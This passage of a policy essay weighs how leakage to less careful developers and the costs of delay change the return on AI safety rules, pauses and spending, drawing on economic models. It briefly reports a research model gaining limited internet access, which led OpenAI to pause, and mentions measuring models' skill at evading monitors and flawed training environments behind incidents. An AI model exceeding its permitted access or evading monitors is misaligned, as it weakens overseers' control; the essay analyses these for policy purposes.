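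Researchers have much better data on where people went when American states began requiring adult websites to check visitors' ages. Twenty-five states have passed such laws since 2023, and several prominent sites, including Pornhub, responded by restricting access for everyone in those states. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, tracked individuals' browsing. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the top adult sites, 50 were on sites that ignored the law and never restricted access. Of the other 50 hours, 30 continued through VPNs, 10 moved to the sites that ignored the law and 10 stopped.

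Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, used Google searches instead, comparing each state that passed a law with a weighted blend of states that had not. Three months after a law passed, searches for the largest site that complied were down 51%, searches for a large site that did not comply were up 48%, and searches for VPNs were up 24%. These percentages have different bases, so they can't be added or subtracted. Searches also show what people looked for rather than what they did, although the researchers found that search interest had tracked visits closely.

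Zeve Sanderson, one of the researchers, said the laws seem to push users towards "potentially less regulated & more dangerous alternatives", according to the magazine Reason. The browsing data only partly support this. Most of the browsing time that got around the restrictions was spent on the same sites through a VPN, and only a fifth of the affected hours moved to sites that ignored the law. Neither study measured whether those sites were more dangerous.

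Adult websites are an extreme case because they are mostly free and very similar. For everyday requests, chatbots are nearly as interchangeable, and leakage from a refusal could be just as high. The most capable models have fewer substitutes. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If so, refusing a task that only the best model can do works for a few months, until a less careful supplier can offer it.

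Nobody seems to have measured what share of users get an answer from another model after one refuses, or what share of customers leave when a company holds a model back. Companies that resell access to many developers' models could probably estimate the first share, because they can see when a customer sends a refused request to a second model.

### What developers do if rivals go ahead

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, account for possible leakage in their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more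 protective than the other developer's. OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, so the clause may have changed.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to stop training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop unilaterally. It reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

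This reasoning is sound if leakage is close to 100%, because a dangerous system that everybody can already get does little extra harm when a second company sells it. It is much weaker if leakage is 30%. The policies don't contain an estimate of leakage, so the company has to make its own when it stands to gain from a high one.

OpenAI's conditions prevent two companies that both follow them from loosening their safeguards in response to each other, since neither may do so first. But a single careless developer could trigger the clause for every company that has one.

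### Other ways to make a model more capable

A limit can also shift work within the companies that obey it. Developers train a chatbot in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for success. Researchers score pretraining by its loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. A lower loss is better, and a model that always gave the right piece a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss.

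In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his company's loss figures and proposed "common limits" for all developers, based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had got better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

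Loss does not register what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's loss figures with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the numbers:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
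| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss, though their scores rose from 130 to 140.

Companies could also make their loss look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

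Kaplan's last objection is that if companies are not allowed to improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk that models stop doing what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

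The scores show that reinforcement learning can stand in for better pretraining, but not how much more reinforcement learning a limit on pretraining would cause. OpenAI made o1 and o3 when no limit existed, because reinforcement learning worked, and companies would keep expanding it without a limit. A limit would therefore raise total risk only if the extra reinforcement learning it caused did more harm than the slower pretraining prevented, and nobody has measured either amount.

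Larsen and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think the limit would do good on balance. In their view, the gap Kaplan describes is a reason to add further limits but does not make this one harmful. However, they also find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce an AI that does research better than any human. Such a system could then probably build smarter ones despite the limit. If so, a limit on pretraining alone would gain little time.

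Larsen and colleagues also worry that during a slowdown, companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, creating a backlog they call an "overhang". Discussing Kaplan's reply, Lorica (2026) makes a similar point in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, arguing that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Thieves or leakers could pass the methods to developers outside the agreement, or a company could use them all at once when the limit ended and nearly catch up to where it would have been without the slowdown. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on pretraining methods too. They add that a backlog makes a slowdown harmful only if the harm from the later sprint outweighs the benefit of the extra time.

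Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's abilities, its skill at evading monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A limit on the finished model's abilities is harder to get around because it counts every gain, however the company achieved it. But the company can't measure those abilities until the model exists.

Limits on computing power have the same gap as limits on loss. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer.

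### Defenders who go without

Some people will neither switch supplier nor find another route, and will do without. Their share is c in the formula for total risk. In computer security they may be the defenders, because defenders use the same skill to find flaws they need to fix as attackers use to find flaws to exploit.

On October 21, 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026). If those models had refused to search for flaws, these two would have remained until someone else found them, perhaps a criminal using a model that doesn't refuse.

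Leakage could easily be higher among attackers than among defenders. A bank's security team buys from approved suppliers and follows its contracts, so a refusal may stop its work. A criminal can download an open-weight model and strip out its refusals. A measure aimed at both groups would then mostly hold back the defenders. There seem to be no published figures on leakage for either group.

The PHP case also shows why developers hesitate. Word of the flaws leaked early, and some organisations, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, temporarily limited access to their sites. Within five days attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, although nobody had reported mass attacks. Finding the flaws helped defenders only because the fixes came quickly. This is a reason to give a powerful model to trusted defenders first, rather than withhold it from everyone or release it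 to all.

Cryptography is a harder case because replacing a broken code can take years. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research after the companies' models found weaknesses. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing down in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She favours careful disclosure but thinks no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If others would soon find the same weakness, a pause only leaves defenders unaware of it.

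Her argument depends on how soon that would be. If only two companies' unreleased models can find these weaknesses, attackers gain little from a pause of a few months. Defenders also gain little unless they use the time to replace the vulnerable systems, which they can do only if someone tells them which ones are vulnerable. The companies announced no pause in their joint statement on December 5. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping with new attacks, which is closer to what Goldwasser recommends than to what the agency reportedly asked for.

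### What keeps the work from leaving

Few companies can train a frontier model, so the work that a pause interrupts has few places to go. Both leading American developers paused or delayed such work in autumn 2026. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

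If Amodei's estimate of the lead over Chinese developers is right, OpenAI's 11 days used up 3% to 6% of that lead, and Anthropic's six weeks used up 12% to 23%. The lead over other American companies is much shorter, and if it is three months, six weeks is almost half of it. So a short pause is unlikely to put a Chinese developer ahead, but it could easily make a company fall behind its American rivals. Amodei still opposes a full stop, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

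The lead may be less secure than it looks. If a company can advance the frontier with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, more developers may be able to afford to do so than outsiders had assumed. Kaplan thinks computing power may still be the most important resource in AI research, however.

Rivals can also copy a safety practice instead of taking the customers. Amodei calls this copying the "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take more interest in the practice. As an executive, he has an obvious stake in this claim, and he concedes that commercial pressure to cut corners is also real.

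In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss figures would help competitors, but he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. About two weeks later, Kaplan published Anthropic's figures, saying he was responding in kind. But a company gives up little by publishing a chart, and would give up far more by matching a six-week delay.

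Agreements reduce leakage by restricting the places where the work would otherwise go. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists them as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and reports that Washington is considering giving the accord legal force. No Chinese developer signed, and Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list.

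*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." These measures run alongside development and would have pushed little work elsewhere even without an agreement. Companies most need their rivals to stop too when they pause, and the accord does not reduce what a company loses by pausing.

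Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI would go further. On November 30 they proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). This remains a proposal, and Anthropic has offered to work on shared measures but has not accepted perplexity as a sufficient one. The two companies' existing perplexity figures are also hard to compare. Anthropic's models split text into smaller pieces, which lowers the perplexity per piece and would make Anthropic seem closer to a common limit than it is (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

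OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* acknowledges that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. An agreement among American companies alone would last only as long as their lead. Amodei estimates that Chinese developers would reach the limit within 6 to 12 months at their current pace, though they might also slow down if some of their progress comes from studying American models. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. So far the two governments have set up a hotline for reporting incidents, which does not limit what either country's companies may train.

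## How substitution and delay change the return on AI safety measures

Whether a pause or a testing rule is worth having depends on how much risk it removes for what it costs. The return on a safety measure is the catastrophe risk it removes, valued in lives or welfare, divided by its full cost:

**Return = (cut in the chance of a catastrophe × lives a catastrophe would take) / (money spent + delay cost)**

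The costs must also be measured in lives. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), so a measure that costs $1 billion has to save at least 100 lives to be worthwhile. Leakage changes the numerator, the net number of lives saved, and can make it negative. Delay adds to the denominator, the costs, which can make a measure not worth taking. Delay can also reduce the numerator or make it negative if existing models are dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe while everybody waits for safer ones.

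### Leakage

The numbers in this example are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a rule halves the risk from developers who obey it (Δ = 0.5), and outside developers create three times as much risk for the same work as those developers did before the rule (s = 3). If a share d of the work moves to outside developers, the rule removes 0.5 × (1 − d) of the original risk and adds 2 × d. These amounts are equal when d = 0.5 / (0.5 + 3 − 1) = 0.2, so the rule does not reduce total risk if 20% of the work moves.

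Smaller amounts of leakage cancel part of the gain in proportion:

**Share of the gain that survives = 1 − leakage / break-even leakage**

If a safety rule breaks even when 20% of the restricted activity moves to a riskier substitute, then 10% leakage halves the rule's safety gain. At 30% leakage, the rule increases total risk by half as much as it would have reduced it with no leakage.

| Cut in compliant developers' risk | Outside developers' risk (compliant = 1) | Break-even leakage |
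|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 50% |
| 50% | 3 | 20% |
| 50% | 10 | 5% |
| 10% | 3 | 5% |
| 90% | 3 | 31% |

A weak rule starts to increase total risk after driving away less work than a strong one, so it is the safer choice only if it drives away much less work. As with infant seats, the break-even point depends only on the ratios of the risks, so it is 20% whether compliant developers have a 10% or a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe.

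The formula fits AI less well than it fits air travel. A careless developer who is years behind may pose almost no risk of catastrophe, and work that moves to that developer adds to the risk only if it brings a dangerous model closer. The risk could therefore stay low for a while and then jump.

Safety methods can also spread. Suppose outside developers already do a fifth as much work as compliant developers, and what the compliant developers learn under the rule cuts the outsiders' risk by 10%. At 20% leakage, the rule would still remove 0.12 units of risk, about a quarter of the original gain. But Binder (2021) warns in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger, because people who care only about their own survival should accept bigger gambles than humanity should.

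### Delay

Suppose that AI would save 1 million lives a year. A one-month delay would then lead to about 83,000 deaths that AI could have prevented. A catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people would kill about 96,000 times as many, so the delay would save as many lives as it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of that catastrophe by about 0.001 percentage points.

Now suppose that AI would prevent all of the world's 60 million or so deaths a year. A month's delay would mean 5 million more deaths, and the required cut would be about 0.06 percentage points, or 1 in 1,600. Both cases are illustrations, and the second is an upper limit on lives saved, since no technology could prevent every death as soon as it arrived.

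The table combines the two effects for an invented measure that costs $1 billion and, before leakage, cuts the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, which saves an expected 8 million lives. Each figure is the number of lives the measure saves for every life lost because of it. The break-even leakage is again 20%.

| Leakage | No delay | One month's delay, AI saves 1 million a year | One month's delay, AI saves 60 million a year |
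|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80,000 | 96 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 40,000 | 48 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | adds 2 million expected deaths | adds 2 million, plus the delay | adds 2 million, plus the delay |

Delay greatly reduces the return, because the lives lost to it are worth far more than the measure's budget. In the middle column, the measure is still very worthwhile until leakage nears the break-even level. It stops being worthwhile only if AI would save tens of millions of lives a year and leakage removes much of the gain.

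### How much risk the benefits can justify

Economists have mostly asked a different question, which is how much danger the benefits of AI are worth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that a journal published the following year, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by g = 10% a year but has a chance δ each year of killing everyone. Society should keep running it until

**v = g / δ**

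where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is about 6. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

If δ is 1%, g / δ is 10, and society should run the AI until v climbs from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption, consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster (a "risk aversion" of 2), v reaches 10 after consumption rises 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% chance of extinction. If δ is 2%, society should not run the AI at all under either assumption.

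In a second model, society faces the danger only once, when it adopts the AI. With risk aversion of 2, adoption is worthwhile if the chance of extinction is below 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise that limit only to 7.1%, because the benefit people get from consumption is capped. But if the AI also halves death rates, so that people live 200 years instead of 100, the limit rises to 29%. Longer lives, like extinction, change how many years people live, and the value of those extra years is not capped in the same way.

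Jones described his values for δ as "completely made up". The paper leaves out leakage and mentions delay only in its conclusion, as something that could make sense while the risk is falling. If delay is added to the second model, with risk aversion of 2 and a starting risk of 2%, postponing AI for a year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by about 0.16 percentage points when AI only speeds up growth, or about 0.6 points when it also halves death rates. Those thresholds are not in the paper but follow from its equations. Houlden (2024) extended the model to pauses in a post on *‘The AI Dilemma’* and reported in August 2025 that the code had contained an error. With the corrected code, a pause is worthwhile under some assumptions.

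Leakage would change the conclusion more. Jones compares a world that uses AI with one that doesn't, but a single country cannot choose a world without AI. A country that refuses a 6% gamble because its limit is 4.9% still bears the risk if another country takes the gamble, and may miss some of the benefit.

The 2025 paper assumes that AI will arrive and asks how much to spend on making it safer. The answer is a product of three numbers:

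**s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V**

Here s is the share of national income to spend, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises 1%, δ is the chance of extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption, which is about 180. With η of 0.01 and δ of 1%, which Jones regards as cautious, s is nearly 1.8%. In the full calculation, spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and spending a whole year's income would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of income every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

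Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. Optimal spending to reduce the risk averaged 8.1% of income, though it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4% of national income to avoid COVID-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%.

This model includes neither leakage nor delay, but leakage would act like a reduction in the share of the risk that spending can remove. If that share falls from one-half to one-fifth, the best level of spending falls from 15.8% to 5.9%. Solving Jones's equation shows that the best level reaches zero when the share is about 12%, so leakage would have to cancel about three-quarters of the gain before spending stopped being worthwhile. In the earlier example with a 20% break-even, that is 15% leakage. Funding safety research probably causes much less,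 since it doesn't take a product away from anybody. The case for spending is therefore stronger than the case for rules that hold AI back, which must also account for the effects of delay.

### How long to wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might cure ageing. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 with it, the life expectancy of someone who keeps a healthy 20-year-old's death rate forever. Launching at once then gives a higher life expectancy than never launching if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This is true for any x below about 97%.

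The more useful question is when to launch if safety research keeps lowering that chance. Let m₀ be today's death rate (1/40 a year), m₁ the rate after success (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. Rearranging Bostrom's equation gives the risk at which to stop waiting:

**Launch when the risk falls to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)**

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the gain from delaying the launch another year equals the loss when the risk is about 19%. At that level, one more year would cut the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and they would have had an 81% chance of surviving the launch, so the loss is also about two points.

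| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | wait 14 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily. Bostrom's later versions add discounting, better quality of life and safety tests, and the best choice in them is usually a pause of months or a few years. That pause comes after a capable system exists, when researchers can study it directly.

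Acemoglu and Lensman reach a very different answer. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can each switch to a new technology that grows faster but may turn out to be disastrous. Some sectors would then be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt when

**extra output now > chance of disaster now × chance of getting stuck × loss if stuck**

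Waiting helps because each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one will ever come. In the paper's example, that chance starts at 20%, and by its formula falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. The best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points.

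A better technology should spread more slowly because the damage it can do grows along with it. In a sector where a disaster would do damage worth three times the sector's output, getting stuck with the technology would cost about 190 years of today's output at the lower growth rate and about 1,050 years at the higher one, while the short delay costs little by comparison.

Much of the disagreement with Bostrom comes from different assumptions about the benefits of AI. Acemoglu and Lensman count only output, while nearly all of Bostrom's benefit is longer life. Counting longer life also raises Jones's limit from 4.9% to 29%. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people learn mainly by using it, as with driverless cars, they learn less by waiting, and Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that experiments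 in a few sectors might then be better. Their model fully includes the losses from delay but no leakage, because its planner controls the whole economy. If firms could move the risky work abroad and the damage still reached the home country, the case for a 40-year rollout in one country would be much weaker.

Pausing also has a danger that Bostrom's basic model omits, which is that existing models may cause a catastrophe while everybody waits. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, puts the value of a month's pause at

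**(safety knowledge gained in a month × danger still ahead) − danger of the current model during that month**

Gan applies this to a scenario from the AI Futures Project, in which AI takes 18 months to go from automating programmers to outperforming the best human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A pause helps most at the start and does harm after month 16, when the current model is already dangerous and little of the transition remains to be made safer. Pausing for a year at the start and using the freed computing power for safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe to 15%.

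That seems to contradict Bostrom's advice to pause late, but Gan finds that waiting can be better if stronger models make safety research more productive and early lessons lose their value as models change. If productivity triples over the period and half the early knowledge becomes useless, the best time to start a pause moves to month 9. The timing therefore depends on whether today's safety research will apply to later systems, which nobody knows yet. Gan's numbers are judgments about a scenario rather than estimates.

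### What rivals do to these models

Bostrom lists leakage among the ways a pause could backfire, since work may "shift towards less scrupulous actors or less cooperative states". The equations leave this out. To include it, suppose each year of waiting brings a 10% chance that a less careful developer launches first, and that such a launch has a 50% chance of killing everyone. If safety work still removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the careful developer should launch when its own risk falls to 32%, instead of 19% without leakage. Starting from 50%, it should wait about four years instead of nine.

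This argument can also justify racing, since each developer may believe that its rivals are the careless ones. Two developers who each put the other's risk at 50% would both wait less and launch more dangerous systems than either wanted. An agreement that lowers the chance of a rival launching first helps by letting everyone wait longer.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a rival that starts six months behind the leader and gets 81% of its early progress by picking up the leader's methods. If the leader stops, the rival has less and less to copy and needs 12 months to catch up. A pause therefore slows the rival too, which is the opposite of leakage, but only until the rival catches up.

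Some domestic rules fare worse in the same model. A cap on monthly risk and a requirement to do research with older AI models each lower the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the world's overall risk of one. They slow the leader near the end, when a rival that catches up will have very capable systems. Rules that reserve a minimum share of computing power for customers and safety work instead spread the delay over the whole period. The result depends on the model's invented inputs, but it shows that a rule can backfire even if no customer or researcher moves to a rival.

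### Where infant seats and reactors stop being a guide

The FAA could count crashes and miles, and researchers can estimate how many people a coal plant kills. AI catastrophe has never happened, so there is no similar record for estimating its risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, but these answers are opinions.

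This uncertainty matters much more for delay than for leakage, because the break-even for delay depends on the absolute risk. If AI would prevent 60 million deaths a year, a year's delay must cut the risk by at least 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. Halving a 10% risk would then justify more than six years of delay, and halving a 0.1% risk would justify less than a month. If AI would instead save 1 million lives a year, both delays could be 60 times as long.

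A second difference is that infant seat rules and nuclear closures trade some deaths for others of the same kind, and the survivors can notice a mistake and change the rule. After extinction, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake or enjoy the benefits that justified the risk. Jones's planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, because each person's risk is the same. Jones acknowledges that many people see these outcomes differently, and that their view would lower the limit on acceptable risk.

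Delay also postpones some benefits rather than eliminating them. Someone whose income rises a month late loses only that month's gain, whereas a person who dies a month before a cure arrives gets nothing from it. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the technology keeps improving while a sector waits, so a sector that adopts it a year late goes straight to the latest version. If progress instead depends on use, waiting a year also delays later improvements by a year, and the loss is larger. If a shortage of clinical trials determines when patients get new drugs, pausing AI training for a month would cause hardly any additional deaths.

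Counting years of life instead of lives also makes delay less harmful relative to extinction. If AI would give the average person it saves ten more years, while extinction would take 40 years from the average person alive, the cut in extinction risk needed to make up for a month's delay drops from 0.06 to about 0.016 percentage points. Under Bostrom's assumptions this difference disappears, because a person who dies just before ageing becomes curable loses as many years as a person who dies in the catastrophe.

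In one respect, the analogy may make AI rules look worse than they are. The infant-seat rule backfires if even a tiny share of families drive instead, because flying is already so safe. Nobody has shown that frontier AI development is comparably safe, so a rule may have a lot of risk to remove. But if careful developers became much safer while others did not, less leakage would be enough to make a rule backfire. If outsiders were 100 times as risky as compliant developers were before the rule, even a rule that removed all the risk from compliant developers would backfire above 1% leakage.

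### Counting future generations

All the calculations so far, apart from those in Jones's first paper, count only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might be born later. A short delay harms future people very little, because they get the technology anyway. If 80 billion future people count equally with the 8 billion alive, the reduction in extinction risk needed to justify a given delay is one-eleventh as large.

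Deaths from old age do not end humanity, so the ordinary death rate is then no longer the main reason to hurry in the timing problem. The reason to hurry is now the chance that something else, such as a war or a pandemic, wipes everyone out first. Binder worked with a timing rule of this kind. If that other danger is 0.1% a year (an invented figure) and safety work removes 10% of the remaining AI risk each year, the best time to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to about 0.9%, instead of Bostrom's 19%. Starting from a 50% risk, the wait grows from 9 years to about 38.

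Bostrom deliberately leaves future people out of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the acceleration the paper argues for "abhorrent". A commenter defending the paper online argued that voters and governments put little weight on people who might exist in future millennia, so public decisions usually rest on an even narrower basis. That is true, but it doesn't justify the narrow basis. Many people alive today also want the world to continue after them, and counting only their own years of life leaves that out.

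Jones finds one case in which giving more weight to later generations favours taking the risk. For an AI that only brings unlimited consumption, the extra weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If the AI also halves death rates, the extra weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation enjoys the longer lives. This result assumes that the choice is now or never. If society could wait ten years and get the same longer lives at a tenth of the risk, later generations would gain far more from the lower risk than they lost from the delay.

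People who favour strict measures can therefore make a strong case against the delay objection. Even on the assumptions most favourable to AI, a month's delay is justified if it cuts the chance of extinction by 0.06 percentage points, and the required cut is much smaller if future people are counted. But a small required cut is not evidence that a measure achieves it. No test could show that a month of extra checks had lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and supporters of any useless rule that slows AI down could make the same claim.

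Leakage is a stronger objection to strict measures than delay. Valuing the future more highly makes delay seem less important, but it multiplies the harm from a measure that sends dangerous work to careless developers as much as it multiplies the benefit from one that doesn't. If leakage is above the break-even level, the measure isn't worthwhile however high the stakes are. Someone who takes extinction very seriously therefore has the most reason to ask where the work would go, and to prefer measures that give developers little reason to move it, such as safety research and testing alongside development.
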